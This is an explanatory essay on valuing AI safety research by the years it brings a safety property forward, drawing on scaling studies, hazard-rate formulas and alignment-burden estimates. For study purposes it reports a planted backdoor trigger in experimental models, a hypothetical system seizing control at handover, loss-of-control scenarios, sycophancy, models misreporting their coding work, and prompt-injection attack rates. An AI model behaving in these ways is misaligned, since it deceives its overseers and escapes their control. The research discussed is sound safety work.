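# Valuing safety research by how many years it brings a safety property forward

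## Safety problems that larger models might solve unaided

AI safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, partly by fixing particular flaws, such as stating falsehoods confidently or breaking their rules when a user words a request cleverly. Some of these flaws fade as companies make their systems larger and more capable, even if nobody tries to remove them. People who plan or fund safety research therefore have to judge how much it is worth to remove such a flaw sooner.

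A safety property is a measurable feature of an AI system that lowers the chance or size of harm, with a stated target level. Examples include truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). Without a target level, such as giving false answers to fewer than one in a hundred of a given set of medical questions, there is no way to date when models become truthful.

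Most current AI systems are built on a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a developer trains to predict text. Scaling the model means giving it more parameters and more text, and therefore more computation. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) approximates the number of arithmetic operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, so doubling both quadruples the computation. Scaling is appealing partly because its returns are predictable. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grow, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) notes that some of these curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. That single-author preprint starts from the premise that no comparable law exists for safety, and looks for something similar.

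Scale alone means more training compute, more data and better general training methods, with no research aimed at the safety property in question. It includes a more efficient training algorithm but excludes ten thousand trick questions written to stop a model repeating medical myths.

### What size fixes and what it leaves

Some failures come from ignorance. A small model that has picked up the folk belief that cold weather gives people colds will repeat it, while a larger model has learned more medicine and can better tell which of two claims the evidence supports. TruthfulQA tests for this sort of failure with 817 questions about common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues found that scores on its multiple-choice version closely tracked general ability across the chat models they examined. But in an earlier study included in Canale's survey, the largest models were the least truthful, and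 adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to Ren and colleagues' paper, that truthfulness tracked scale less closely among weaker models.

Other failures persist because a model can get better at a task without paying more attention to its dangers. For example, if a household robot is told to warm some soup, a weak model may write a plan that the robot cannot carry out, while a strong model writes one that works but may still put the metal spoon in the microwave with the bowl. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that larger models produced more workable plans, but their safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57% across all sizes and improved only about a sixth as fast as planning ability. Among the open models, the overall share of safe plans rose with size, but mostly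 because more of the plans could be carried out, so the rise could be mistaken for progress on safety.

Some abilities are themselves hazardous. A model that knows more biology also knows more of the biology that would help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues examined a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and found that more capable models were more dangerous in all three fields. That seems hard to avoid unless someone deliberately removes the knowledge or blocks its use.

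These trends can reverse. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, got worse with capability in the 2024 chat models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found the larger Pro model more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better) but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). Something other than size must have changed between the generations, most likely the training. Canale concludes that a scaling trend applies to a particular combination of risk, training method and test, not to the risk in general. In five of the seven risk categories in the preprint's survey, published studies report both increases and decreases in risk with model size, and most of those studies compare only two to five sizes.

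Results from recent models give no reason to assume that safety improves along with capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on scenarios about human rights and found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its tendency towards dangerous behaviour. Anyone who expects scale to improve safety therefore needs to specify which safety property they mean and give evidence that it will improve.

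### The bitter lesson for safety research

Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" as saying that researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, but methods that use more computation keep beating them. In chess, for example, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game.

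Ren and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety. More computation reliably brings more general capability. If a test measures a safety property well and its scores correlate with capability, the property will probably improve in more capable models, even if today's models do badly on it. A researcher might therefore do better to choose a problem that larger models will still have. On this view, safety research should anticipate the flaws of future models and "deemphasize issues likely to be resolved through model scaling". Ren and colleagues would also judge a new safety technique partly by whether it makes the safety property improve with scale. For example, once developers widely use a technique that makes robustness rise with capability, robustness researchers can move on to another problem.

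According to the paper, researchers "may" do better to redirect their efforts. In the companion post, adamk and colleagues wrote more bluntly that properties that track capability "can be left to capabilities researchers", whose job is to make models better in general. They reasoned that if AI systems come to do much of AI research and progress speeds up sharply, safety work may get only a small amount of compute, which would be wasted on work the rest of the field was going to do anyway.

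Their advice is about where to assign the next researcher, and they did not claim that capability makes AI safe overall. A model's truthfulness and its knowledge of weapons can increase together, so total risk may rise even while half the safety benchmarks improve.

This seems right as a point about opportunity cost, but the step from a correlation to a forecast is shakier. A commenter on the companion post noted that more capable models tend to come out later and so may have received more safety work, which would produce the same correlation. A co-author of the post replied that correlations do not establish causation and that nobody should assume they will persist in more capable models or under new safety techniques, but he defended them as a practical place to start. If the commenter is right, part of the apparent effect of scale comes from accumulated safety research, and moving researchers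 to other problems because of the trend would weaken it.

The argument also leaves out when the improvement will happen. A property that will probably improve in more capable models might do so next spring or in 2035, and people will keep using models in the meantime.

### What waiting costs

The reply to the bitter lesson is that even if a safety property will arrive anyway, getting it sooner can prevent harm in the meantime. Suppose one team finishes a vaccine two years before a rival team would have. The first team has saved the people who would have died in those two years, so its work was worthwhile, but it shouldn't be credited with every life the vaccine ever saves.

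Applying this to AI requires two dates and a rate of harm. As an invented example, suppose hospital pharmacies use AI assistants to answer questions about drug interactions, and the safety property is a false-answer rate below one in a thousand on a fixed set of such questions. Without a special project, the assistants in use would reach that rate in July 2029, mostly because their underlying models keep growing. This is the default date, or T0, when deployed systems would reach the target level without the research being valued. If a team carried out a project to reduce these false answers, the assistants in use would reach the target in January 2028, which is the direct date, or T1. The gap between T1 and T0, here eighteen months, is the speed-up from the project.

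Both dates refer to systems in use. If no company adopts a method until a year after it is published, T1 is a year after publication. T0, the default date, can be earlier than the date at which scale alone would deliver the property, because another team might solve the problem first, or the vendor might do so after enough complaints from hospitals.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a given harm occurs, provided it has not occurred yet. Suppose the harm is a dosing disaster that kills at least ten patients, and its hazard rate is 4% a year while the assistants are unreliable. Half of that risk would remain even with perfectly truthful assistants, because staff also misread labels. The other half, 2% a year, is the attributable risk, which is the most the project could remove. Bringing truthfulness forward by eighteen months would therefore reduce the chance of a disaster by at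 most a little under three percentage points. The hospitals, or whoever is paying, can compare that reduction with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

The answer depends heavily on the dates. If the next generation of models would have reached the target three weeks after the project did, the same hazard gives a benefit of about a tenth of a percentage point, and the bitter lesson was good advice in this case. If pharmacies do not adopt the assistants until 2030, the gap is still eighteen months, but no patient is exposed during it, so the project prevents no harm by this route. For hazardous weapons knowledge, where scale pushes models away from the target, the default date may never come, and both the bitter lesson and the reply to it favour working on the problem. They differ on properties that scale will deliver late, in systems that people already rely on.

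*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a version of this reply about a related subject, speeding up AI applications that would help people deal with catastrophic risks, such as forecasting tools and automated safety research. Forethought expects the market to supply valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and finds it hard to imagine bringing one forward by decades. The most obviously profitable applications may be sped up by only weeks or months, and those with weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years. Forethought still thinks that small speed-ups can matter a great deal. An improvement that the next generation of models will make obsolete can be worth the effort if it comes during a critical period, and a few months may determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against.

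The point about profit probably carries over to safety properties. Hospitals will pay for accurate assistants, so vendors already have a reason to cut false answers, and the default date for that property should be early. Nobody has the same commercial reason to fix a failure that mostly hurts people who are not customers. Forethought also concedes that when work can realistically wait and be done cheaply later, it makes sense to do something else in the meantime.

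The philosopher Toby Ord made an older case for patience in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who works early on a distant risk may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or may do work that mainstream AI research was going to do anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He also gave reasons to start early. One is serial depth, meaning that some research has stages that must be completed in order, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost years. He was less certain about this factor than about the others he discussed. But Ord was writing about a risk that he put 25 to 35 years away, and it is much easier to pick the right problem and approach when the default date is three years off and the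 systems are already in hospitals. The concern that somebody else would have done the work anyway still applies just as much, and estimating T0 is a way to quantify it.

No single text seems to set out the whole method, and its parts come from literatures that have developed mostly separately. Scaling studies, such as those by Ren and colleagues and by Canale, provide evidence on whether models gain a safety property as they grow, and how fast. Work on counterfactual impact compares what a project achieved with what would have happened without it, and credits the project only with the difference. The literature on the timing of risk reduction, which includes Ord's essay, examines when a given amount of effort does the most good. *Safetywashing* does not assign a value to a delay, and Forethought does not convert a speed-up into a probability of harm avoided. The arithmetic that combines these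 parts and the pharmacy figures are illustrations that come from none of these works.

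## How the calculation works

The two dates divide the future into three periods. Before T1, no deployed system has the safety property, so the hazard rate is h0 with or without the research. Between T1 and T0, systems have the property only if the research went ahead, in which case the hazard rate is h1 instead of h0. After T0, systems have the property either way. The research therefore changes the hazard rate only between T1 and T0, and the calculation works out how much safer the world is during that time.

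### From hazard rates to a probability

Risk compounds over time. If a catastrophe has a hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of getting through one month without it is 1 − 0.02/12, and the chance of getting through eighteen months is (1 − 0.02/12)^18, or about 97.0%. As the intervals get shorter than a month, the result approaches exp(−0.03), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −0.03. The 0.03 is 2% a year times 1.5 years. If the rate h changes during the period, its total over the period, written ∫h, replaces 0.03.

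*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses this rule in an economic model of how an AI company should split its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. The model adds up the monthly hazard to get a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

Now write S for the chance of reaching T1 without the catastrophe. With the research, the chance of also getting from T1 to T0 safely is S × exp(−∫h1). Without it, the chance is S × exp(−∫h0). The research is worth the difference:

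Probability of catastrophe avoided = S × [exp(−∫h1) − exp(−∫h0)], with both totals taken over the gap.

S is there because research cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before it is finished. When the risks are small, S is close to 1 and exp(−x) is close to 1 − x, so if the rates are steady the formula shrinks to something anyone can do in their head:

Probability of catastrophe avoided ≈ (h0 − h1) × gap.

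The difference h0 − h1 is the attributable risk. A rarer catastrophe than the one in the pharmacy example might have a hazard rate of 2% a year without the property and 1.5% a year with it. For the same eighteen-month gap, the short formula gives 0.5% × 1.5, or 0.75 percentage points. If the world has reached T1 without a catastrophe, the exact formula gives exp(−0.0225) − exp(−0.03), or 0.73 points. If T1 is still a year away, there is a 2% chance that the catastrophe happens first, which lowers the result to 0.72 points.

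It also makes little difference whether risk compounds continuously or once per period. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses a fixed risk r per century, so the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. The same method with years in place of centuries gives 0.74 points. The uncertainty in any real estimate of the hazard rate will be far larger than the difference between the two methods.

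The exact figure is lower than the short formula's because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. The risk that the short formula counts as avoided in the second year includes cases where the catastrophe had already happened in the first. For a harm that can recur at the same rate, such as a dosing disaster, the short formula gives the exact expected number of disasters avoided.

For a one-time catastrophe, the short formula overstates the benefit by a fraction roughly equal to the total risk. The error is about 3% in the example above, but it is much larger when the risk is high. Gan's main scenario borrows its risk judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. In this scenario, an AI company working at full speed has a 75% chance of permanently losing control of its systems within eighteen months. Moving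 computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on, lowers the chance to 51% and the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.71. The short formula would give a 67-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but the full model gives 24 points. In a milder version, the chance falls from 25% to 14%, and the short formula gives nearly 14 points instead of the correct 11. The policy removes a little under half of the hazard in both versions.

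Hazard rates may also rise or fall during the gap. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the risk of extinction rises by steady increments as AI makes the economy grow exponentially. Suppose the attributable risk is 0.5% a year today and rises by half a percentage point every year. The short formula gives about 2.1 percentage points for an eighteen-month gap that starts in one year, and about 5.1 for one that starts in five years. A planner therefore has to know when the gap starts as well as how long it lasts.

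The formula gives a probability, but its value depends on what happens after T0, because some of the catastrophes avoided by then may only be postponed. If the 1.5% hazard continues, about a quarter of the worlds that the research saved will have met the same catastrophe within twenty years of T0, which reduces the 0.73 points to 0.54. Thorstad argues that if humanity faces the same extinction risk every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century of human life, however high the risk was. Thorstad also argues that reducing the risk is unlikely to have astronomical value unless the danger soon falls to a very low level and stays there.

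### Uncertain dates

Nobody knows T0 in advance, and the average over possible dates can be very different from the most likely date. Suppose there is an 80% chance that scaling produces the property in two years and a 20% chance that it does not do so within ten years, which is as far ahead as the planner looks. Research would produce it in one year. The gap is then one year in the first case and nine years in the second, counting only up to the planner's horizon. The expected gap is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 years, and 1.8 of those years come from the unlikely case.

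A planner who used only the most likely date would calculate a gap of one year and miss more than half of the value. This weakens the bitter lesson as a reason to drop a project. Even if scale will probably fix the problem, most of the project's value can lie in the cases where it does not.

At an attributable risk of 0.5% a year, the short formula gives a value of 1.3 percentage points for 2.6 years. Calculating each case exactly and then averaging gives 1.1 percentage points, because the total risk over nine years is no longer small.

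The ten-year horizon has a large effect on this result. For the same technology, the expected gap would be 1.6 years with a five-year horizon and 4.6 years with a twenty-year horizon. A planner therefore needs a reason to stop counting at a given date, such as the expected retirement of that kind of system. Gan stops counting hazard when AI reaches a level that dominates top human experts, assuming that an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. Someone who doubts that assumption should count for longer, and will put a higher value on properties that may never come from scale.

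If the planner has no reason to single out particular dates, they can give the default date a constant chance of arriving. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the end of a dangerous era similarly. In each period, there is some chance that the era ends and, if it does not, some chance of a catastrophe. In continuous time, if scale delivers the property at a rate of *a* per year and the hazard rate is *h*, the chance that the catastrophe comes before T0 is *h*/(*h* + *a*). If *a* is 0.5, the average wait is two years, and the chance of catastrophe is 3.85% at a hazard of 2% a year and 2.91% at 1.5%. Research that delivered the property today would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.93 percentage points, compared with 1.0 by the short formula.

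The direct date is uncertain too, so the planner should work out the gap between the two dates in each case, count it as zero whenever scale delivers the property first, and then take the average. Suppose scale will deliver the property in exactly two years, while the research will take either one year or three with equal probability. Half the time the research finishes a year early. The other half it finishes late, and the gap counts as zero because scale has already delivered the property. The expected gap is therefore half a year. Subtracting one average date from the other would wrongly give zero, because both routes take two years on average.

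Research can also fail, in which case there is no gap. If the project in the ten-year example has a 50% chance of success however scaling turns out, the expected gap halves from 2.6 years to 1.3. But the chance of success may well depend on how scaling turns out. If a property resists scaling because it is hard to achieve by any method, the research will tend to fail in the cases where it would have mattered most. If it resists scaling because larger models learn the wrong thing from their data, as with hazardous knowledge, a direct fix might be fairly easy. The following invented figures all give the project the same 50% chance of success overall.

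| Chance of success if scale delivers in two years | Chance of success if scale does not deliver | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.3 years |
| 55% | 30% | 0.98 years |
| 45% | 70% | 1.62 years |

A project's chance of success if scale fails to produce the safety property is more useful to a funder than its overall chance of success, which is the same in each of these rows.

### Danger that arrives on one date

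So far the danger has been constant, like the risk of a dosing error, but other dangers arise at a particular moment. Suppose an AI company plans to let a system run its data centres without human approval, and the main danger is that the system will use its new powers against the company as soon as it gets them. The outcome then depends on whether the system has the safety property on the day of the handover.

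Call that date D. If D comes before T1, the research is too late. If D comes at T0 or afterwards, scale has already delivered the property and the research makes no difference. The research matters only if T1 comes no later than D and T0 comes after it. Let q0 be the chance of catastrophe at D without the property and q1 the chance with it. Then:

Probability of catastrophe avoided = P(T1 ≤ D < T0) × (q0 − q1).

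Suppose D is equally likely to fall at any point in a ten-year window, and the eighteen-month gap lies entirely inside that window. The chance that D falls in the gap is 1.5/10, or 0.15. If the property would lower the chance of catastrophe at the handover from 10% to 6%, the research lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 percentage points.

Spreading the same four points evenly over the ten years, at 0.4 a year, and multiplying by 1.5 years also gives 0.6. The single-date version and the short formula agree when the planner has no idea when in the window D will come, but differ once the planner knows something about D. If there is a 60% chance that the handover happens within a particular two-year stretch, and the other 40% is spread evenly over the remaining eight years, a 1.5-year gap inside that stretch matters with probability 0.45. A gap of the same length outside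 the stretch matters with probability 0.075, so the same speed-up is worth six times as much inside the stretch as outside it.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) covers a related problem, in which a solution has to be ready by an unknown date. Cotton-Barratt multiplies the probability of facing a problem by the chance that one more unit of work solves it. That chance falls as the total amount of work grows, so extra work does more good if the date is early, when fewer people have had time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt collected rough guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By the median guess, advanced AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive within twenty years as in the following five decades. Even so, one more unit of work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as one on the late scenario. A second model, in which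 work done now attracts more work later, favoured the late scenario by about half. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the result.

If D comes early, T0 is more likely to fall after it, because scale has had less time to deliver the property and other teams less time to find a solution. The project also has less time, so an early D favours work that can finish quickly.

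D and T0 may both depend on how fast AI systems progress. The company will hand over its data centres when its systems are capable enough, and scale will produce the property when its systems are large enough, so faster progress brings both dates forward. The value of the research may then depend mostly on which of the two levels of capability comes first. If the property always appears in systems a little smaller than those that could run a data centre, scale will produce it in time whether progress is fast or slow, and the research adds nothing. If it always appears in systems a little larger, scale will always produce it too late, and research that finishes before D has its full effect. Treating D as a random date independent of T0 would give the research a middling value in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

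### State risks and step risks

The usual names for these two kinds of danger, state risk and step risk, come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which Toby Ord calls a transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

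Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a medical comparison to distinguish state risks from step risks. Severe heart disease is a state risk, because the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day and that risk adds up for as long as the disease goes untreated. An operation that could cure the disease is a step risk, because the patient might die on the operating table. A drug that makes the disease less dangerous is worth more the earlier it arrives, because the patient spends more time at lower risk. A better surgical technique helps this patient only if it arrives before the operation, and arriving two years before is no better than arriving the day before.

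The yearly formula therefore suits state risks, and the single-date version suits step risks. Confident false answers to pharmacists are a state risk, since each day of use brings more chances for a fatal mistake. Weak resistance to jailbreaks in a publicly available model is also a state risk, since attackers can keep trying. A hidden tendency to seize control is closer to a step risk, since it would show the first time a system had the means.

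People disagree about how much of the danger from AI belongs to each kind. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Bostrom judged the dangers of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the danger of the step itself, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of one of the book's chapters. Gan's scenario assumes that the hazard is split evenly between the two. Bostrom's 2026 paper concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, only gradual deployment and improvement. If so, the step consists of many small steps, and D is spread over months or years.

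Gan's model deals with this by counting step risk for each unit of capability gained and state risk for each month spent at a given level. Suppose T1 and T0 are the dates at which AI reaches two particular levels of capability, and progress between those levels slows to half its speed, so the gap doubles from eighteen months to three years. If the risks are small, the research now avoids twice as much state risk, because people would otherwise be exposed for twice as long. It avoids the same amount of step risk, because AI gains the same amount of capability between the two dates. A planner who faces both kinds of risk can value each separately and add the results, as long as the total is small.

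### What a user has to check

The formula multiplies a gap by a hazard rate. Unless the two are independent, they should be multiplied within each scenario and the results averaged, because multiplying the average gap by the average rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, scale delivers the property after a gap of only six months, but powerful systems are widespread and the attributable risk is 3% a year. If it is slow, the gap is three and a half years and the attributable risk is 0.5% a year. The research avoids 1.5 percentage points of risk in the fast case and 1.75 in the slow one, or about 1.6 on average. Multiplying the average gap of two years by the average risk of 1.75% a year gives 3.5 points, more than twice the correct figure.

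People may also respond to the research. Binder (2021), in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, imagines a planner who can delay launching a superintelligent system while safety work makes the launch less dangerous, but who faces other threats to humanity in the meantime. The planner should launch once waiting no longer improves the overall chance of survival. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the other threats amount to 0.1% a year, that happens when the launch risk is about 1%. By the same reasoning, a government that faces a 1% yearly threat to its own survival would launch at about 9%. Binder points out that spreading a safety technique could therefore increase the total risk, if it makes the system just safe enough for a reckless actor to launch while the launch is still far too dangerous for everyone else. In the single-date version, the research then moves D. Hospitals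 could also react by giving more accurate assistants more responsibility, so the hazard rate after T1 should describe the systems as people will then use them.

Research can also change the pace of AI progress. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of computing power it spends on improving its models reaches the final level of capability after about 22 months rather than 18. If the freed computing power goes to safety research, T0 moves later along with everything else that depends on scale, so the same date no longer corresponds to the same level of capability in the two histories. Safety research that also makes models more capable would have the opposite effect. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the hazard rate for a while, partly because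 society spends less time at each level of technology. When a project is large enough to affect the pace of progress, the gap alone is not enough, and the planner has to compare the total risk in the two histories.

The target level also has to stay fixed and be the level that matters. A model that resists every jailbreak known in 2026 may fail against those of 2028. If research makes a model resistant to known attacks and new ones defeat it six months later, the project has provided six months of safety, however long scaling would have taken to reach the original target. In the pharmacies, a false-answer rate of one in a thousand may be good enough while a pharmacist reads every answer, but far too high once the assistant fills prescriptions by itself.

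The formula assumes that the property appears all at once, but this is less of a problem. Real systems improve gradually, and in Gan's model, safety knowledge also lowers the hazard gradually. But if the hazard rate is going to fall from 2% to 1.5% over several years and research moves the whole decline forward by eighteen months, the short formula still gives 0.75 points, the same as for a sudden drop. The target date misleads only when research speeds up one part of the decline more than another. For example, a project would get far too much credit if it sped up the last small improvement needed to reach the target, after scale had already removed most of the danger.

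Finally, the formula assumes that the research has no effect after T0. It therefore leaves out any later benefit or harm. For example, the pharmacies' vendors might still be using the project's test questions in 2032, or pharmacists who came to trust the assistants early might have stopped checking their answers.

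## Which safety properties improve with scale

The formula requires a default date for each safety property, but scale may never produce some of these properties. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of larger and smaller models, which often differ in safety training as well as size.

### Correlations across chat models

In a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues used the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis. The capability score is the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in test scores, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. For example, Llama-3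 70B Instruct had a capability score of 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat had −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by safety test score, with higher scores counting as safer. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings match, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated anything below 40% as low.

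By that standard, several safety tests looked like tests of ability. The correlation with ability was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model rates conversational answers by criteria meant to match human preferences. Their correlations with training compute were almost the same. The correlation with ability was negative for sycophancy (−66.8%) and for biosecurity (−87.5%), where knowing less about biological weapons counts as safer.

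Three sets of jailbreaks had correlations between −28% and −43%, which suggests that the more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak. But with only 26 models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −28% about one time in six. A safer conclusion is that the more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak.

Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, though they warned against relying on this distinction without measuring. The distinction makes sense for sycophancy, since a model that can answer a question correctly may still agree with a user who gets it wrong.

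A high correlation does not guarantee a default date. If three successively larger models have false-answer rates of 5.3%, 5.2% and 5.1%, their rankings by size and by reliability match perfectly, but pharmacies that need a rate of 0.1% may wait a very long time. The correlations are also two years old and describe models far weaker than those in use now.

### Two ways to score the same property

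Whether a safety property improves with scale can also depend on how researchers measure it. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. Another is root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy at that confidence level. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

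The Brier score rewards a model for being right as well as for being calibrated. Suppose one assistant is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but on yes-or-no questions the first gets a worse Brier score (0.24 compared with 0.098, where lower is better). The RMS calibration error is zero for the first and 0.09 for the second, so it correctly ranks the first as better calibrated.

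A planner using the Brier score would therefore expect scaling to produce well-calibrated models soon, while a planner using the RMS error would have little reason to expect this at all. The RMS error is closer to the safety property, because a pharmacist deciding which of an assistant's answers to check needs its confidence to match how often it is right.

The same thing happens with BBQ, a test of social bias. On questions where the text gives too little information to answer, the correlation between scores and capability was −37.3%. On questions where the text contains the answer, it was 76.8%, because these questions mostly test reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticised developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting scores on the second kind of question as a safety result.

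### The effort needed to correct a larger model

A property that does not improve by itself may still become easier to fix. Canale measures this with the alignment burden, which is the amount of a resource, such as computation, that a given training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that the burden B grows as a power of the model's size N:

B = a × N^α

The exponent α determines how fast the required corrective computation grows with model size. If α is 0.60, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to model size, the correction then takes up a smaller share of it. The share stays constant if α is 1 and grows if α is above 1.

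Canale estimated the exponent for adversarial robustness from another team's published data on Pythia models, which the team had trained to classify text, for example by picking out spam. The team used an automated attack to search for strings of characters that made a classifier answer wrongly, then trained the classifier on the successful attacks. The burden, measured as the computation needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10%, fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. When the team trained against a weaker attack, no model reached the target, so the exponent depends on the method as well as the risk.

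For the other properties, Canale gave corrective training to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Stated dispositions are a model's answers to questions about whether it would want power, wealth or its own survival, or accept correction. The table's last column gives the failure rate before any corrective training.

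| Property | Exponent (95% interval) | Uncorrected failure rate, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (Pythia) | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | Not comparable |
| Truthfulness | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | Falls from 53% to 12% |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | Between 37% and 48% throughout |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) | Rises from 61% to 96% |

Canale classifies sycophancy as undetermined because the exponent could be above or below 1. The planned analysis gave an estimate of 0.89, and two extra training runs on the largest model lowered it to 0.83.

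Of the two columns, only the failure rates show what scale does by itself. As models grow, truthfulness improves, dispositions hardly change and sycophancy gets worse. The exponent shows what happens when somebody tries to fix the problem. For dispositions, the fix takes a shrinking share of the budget as models grow, but without it a larger model gives about as many risky answers as a small one. A low exponent therefore means that a developer could fix the problem more easily, but it does not give a default date for when scale alone would fix it.

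Truthfulness benefits from scale on both measures, partly because Canale set the target at a false-answer rate of 10%. The largest model was already at 12% before any correction, so it needed only a small improvement. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval too wide to classify the result. The truthfulness and disposition results also held in a smaller set of Qwen3 models, although the disposition result depended on the smallest model.

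The burden leaves out the work of finding the failure, which may be most of the work when the failure is hidden. Canale planted a backdoor in five models that made them give a hostile reply whenever a certain trigger appeared. Developers who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples at every model size. When they didn't know the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five models.

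Canale makes no claim about current frontier assistants. The Qwen tests used questions with two possible answers and one training method per risk, and a model may have partly learned the format. The tests are more useful for showing how to measure the burden than for providing numbers for a forecast.

### Why small models can mislead

Even good measurements of small models can give the wrong trend for large ones. Canale proves one version of this, in which the total burden is the sum of several kinds of failure, each growing as its own power of model size. At any size, the exponent of the total is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by how much each kind contributes. As models grow, the fastest-growing kinds make up more of the total, so the average rises. A single power law fitted to small models will therefore underestimate the burden of every larger one.

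For example, suppose it takes 100 hours of work to make a small model resist jailbreaks. Crude jailbreaks take 99 of those hours and have an exponent of 0.5, while subtle ones take one hour and have an exponent of 1.5. A model ten times as large needs about 345 hours. A planner who saw only these two models would estimate an exponent of 0.54 and predict about 4,100 hours for a model a thousand times the original size. The true figure is about 34,800 hours, nearly all of it spent on subtle jailbreaks.

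Canale's results offer weak evidence of this. When the fits include only models with at least seven billion parameters, the truthfulness exponent rises from −0.05 to 0.63 and the disposition exponent from 0.48 to 0.59. But these fits were not part of the planned analysis, and the interval for truthfulness is wide, from 0.07 to 1.19. The proof also assumes that every kind of failure keeps growing or shrinking at its own fixed rate. If some kinds disappear in larger models, extrapolating from small models can make the future look worse than it will be.

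Truthfulness seems to have gone through such a reversal. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared successive model sizes in 14 families of language models. Among the smaller models, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved, but above a certain size the two rose together. The turning point differed between families, and in Phi and Qwen3, which had carefully selected training data, even the smallest models were past it. The reversal may explain why the early study in Canale's survey disagrees with Ren and colleagues. Someone who extrapolated from the early models would have concluded that truthfulness had no default date.

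### What recent models show

Much of the evidence on the newest systems comes from developers comparing a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, its current flagship, with GPT-5.6 Sol. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at settings where the models do little reasoning before they answer. In coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into misreporting its work, Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as Astra.

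Astra also did better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. On a set of 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

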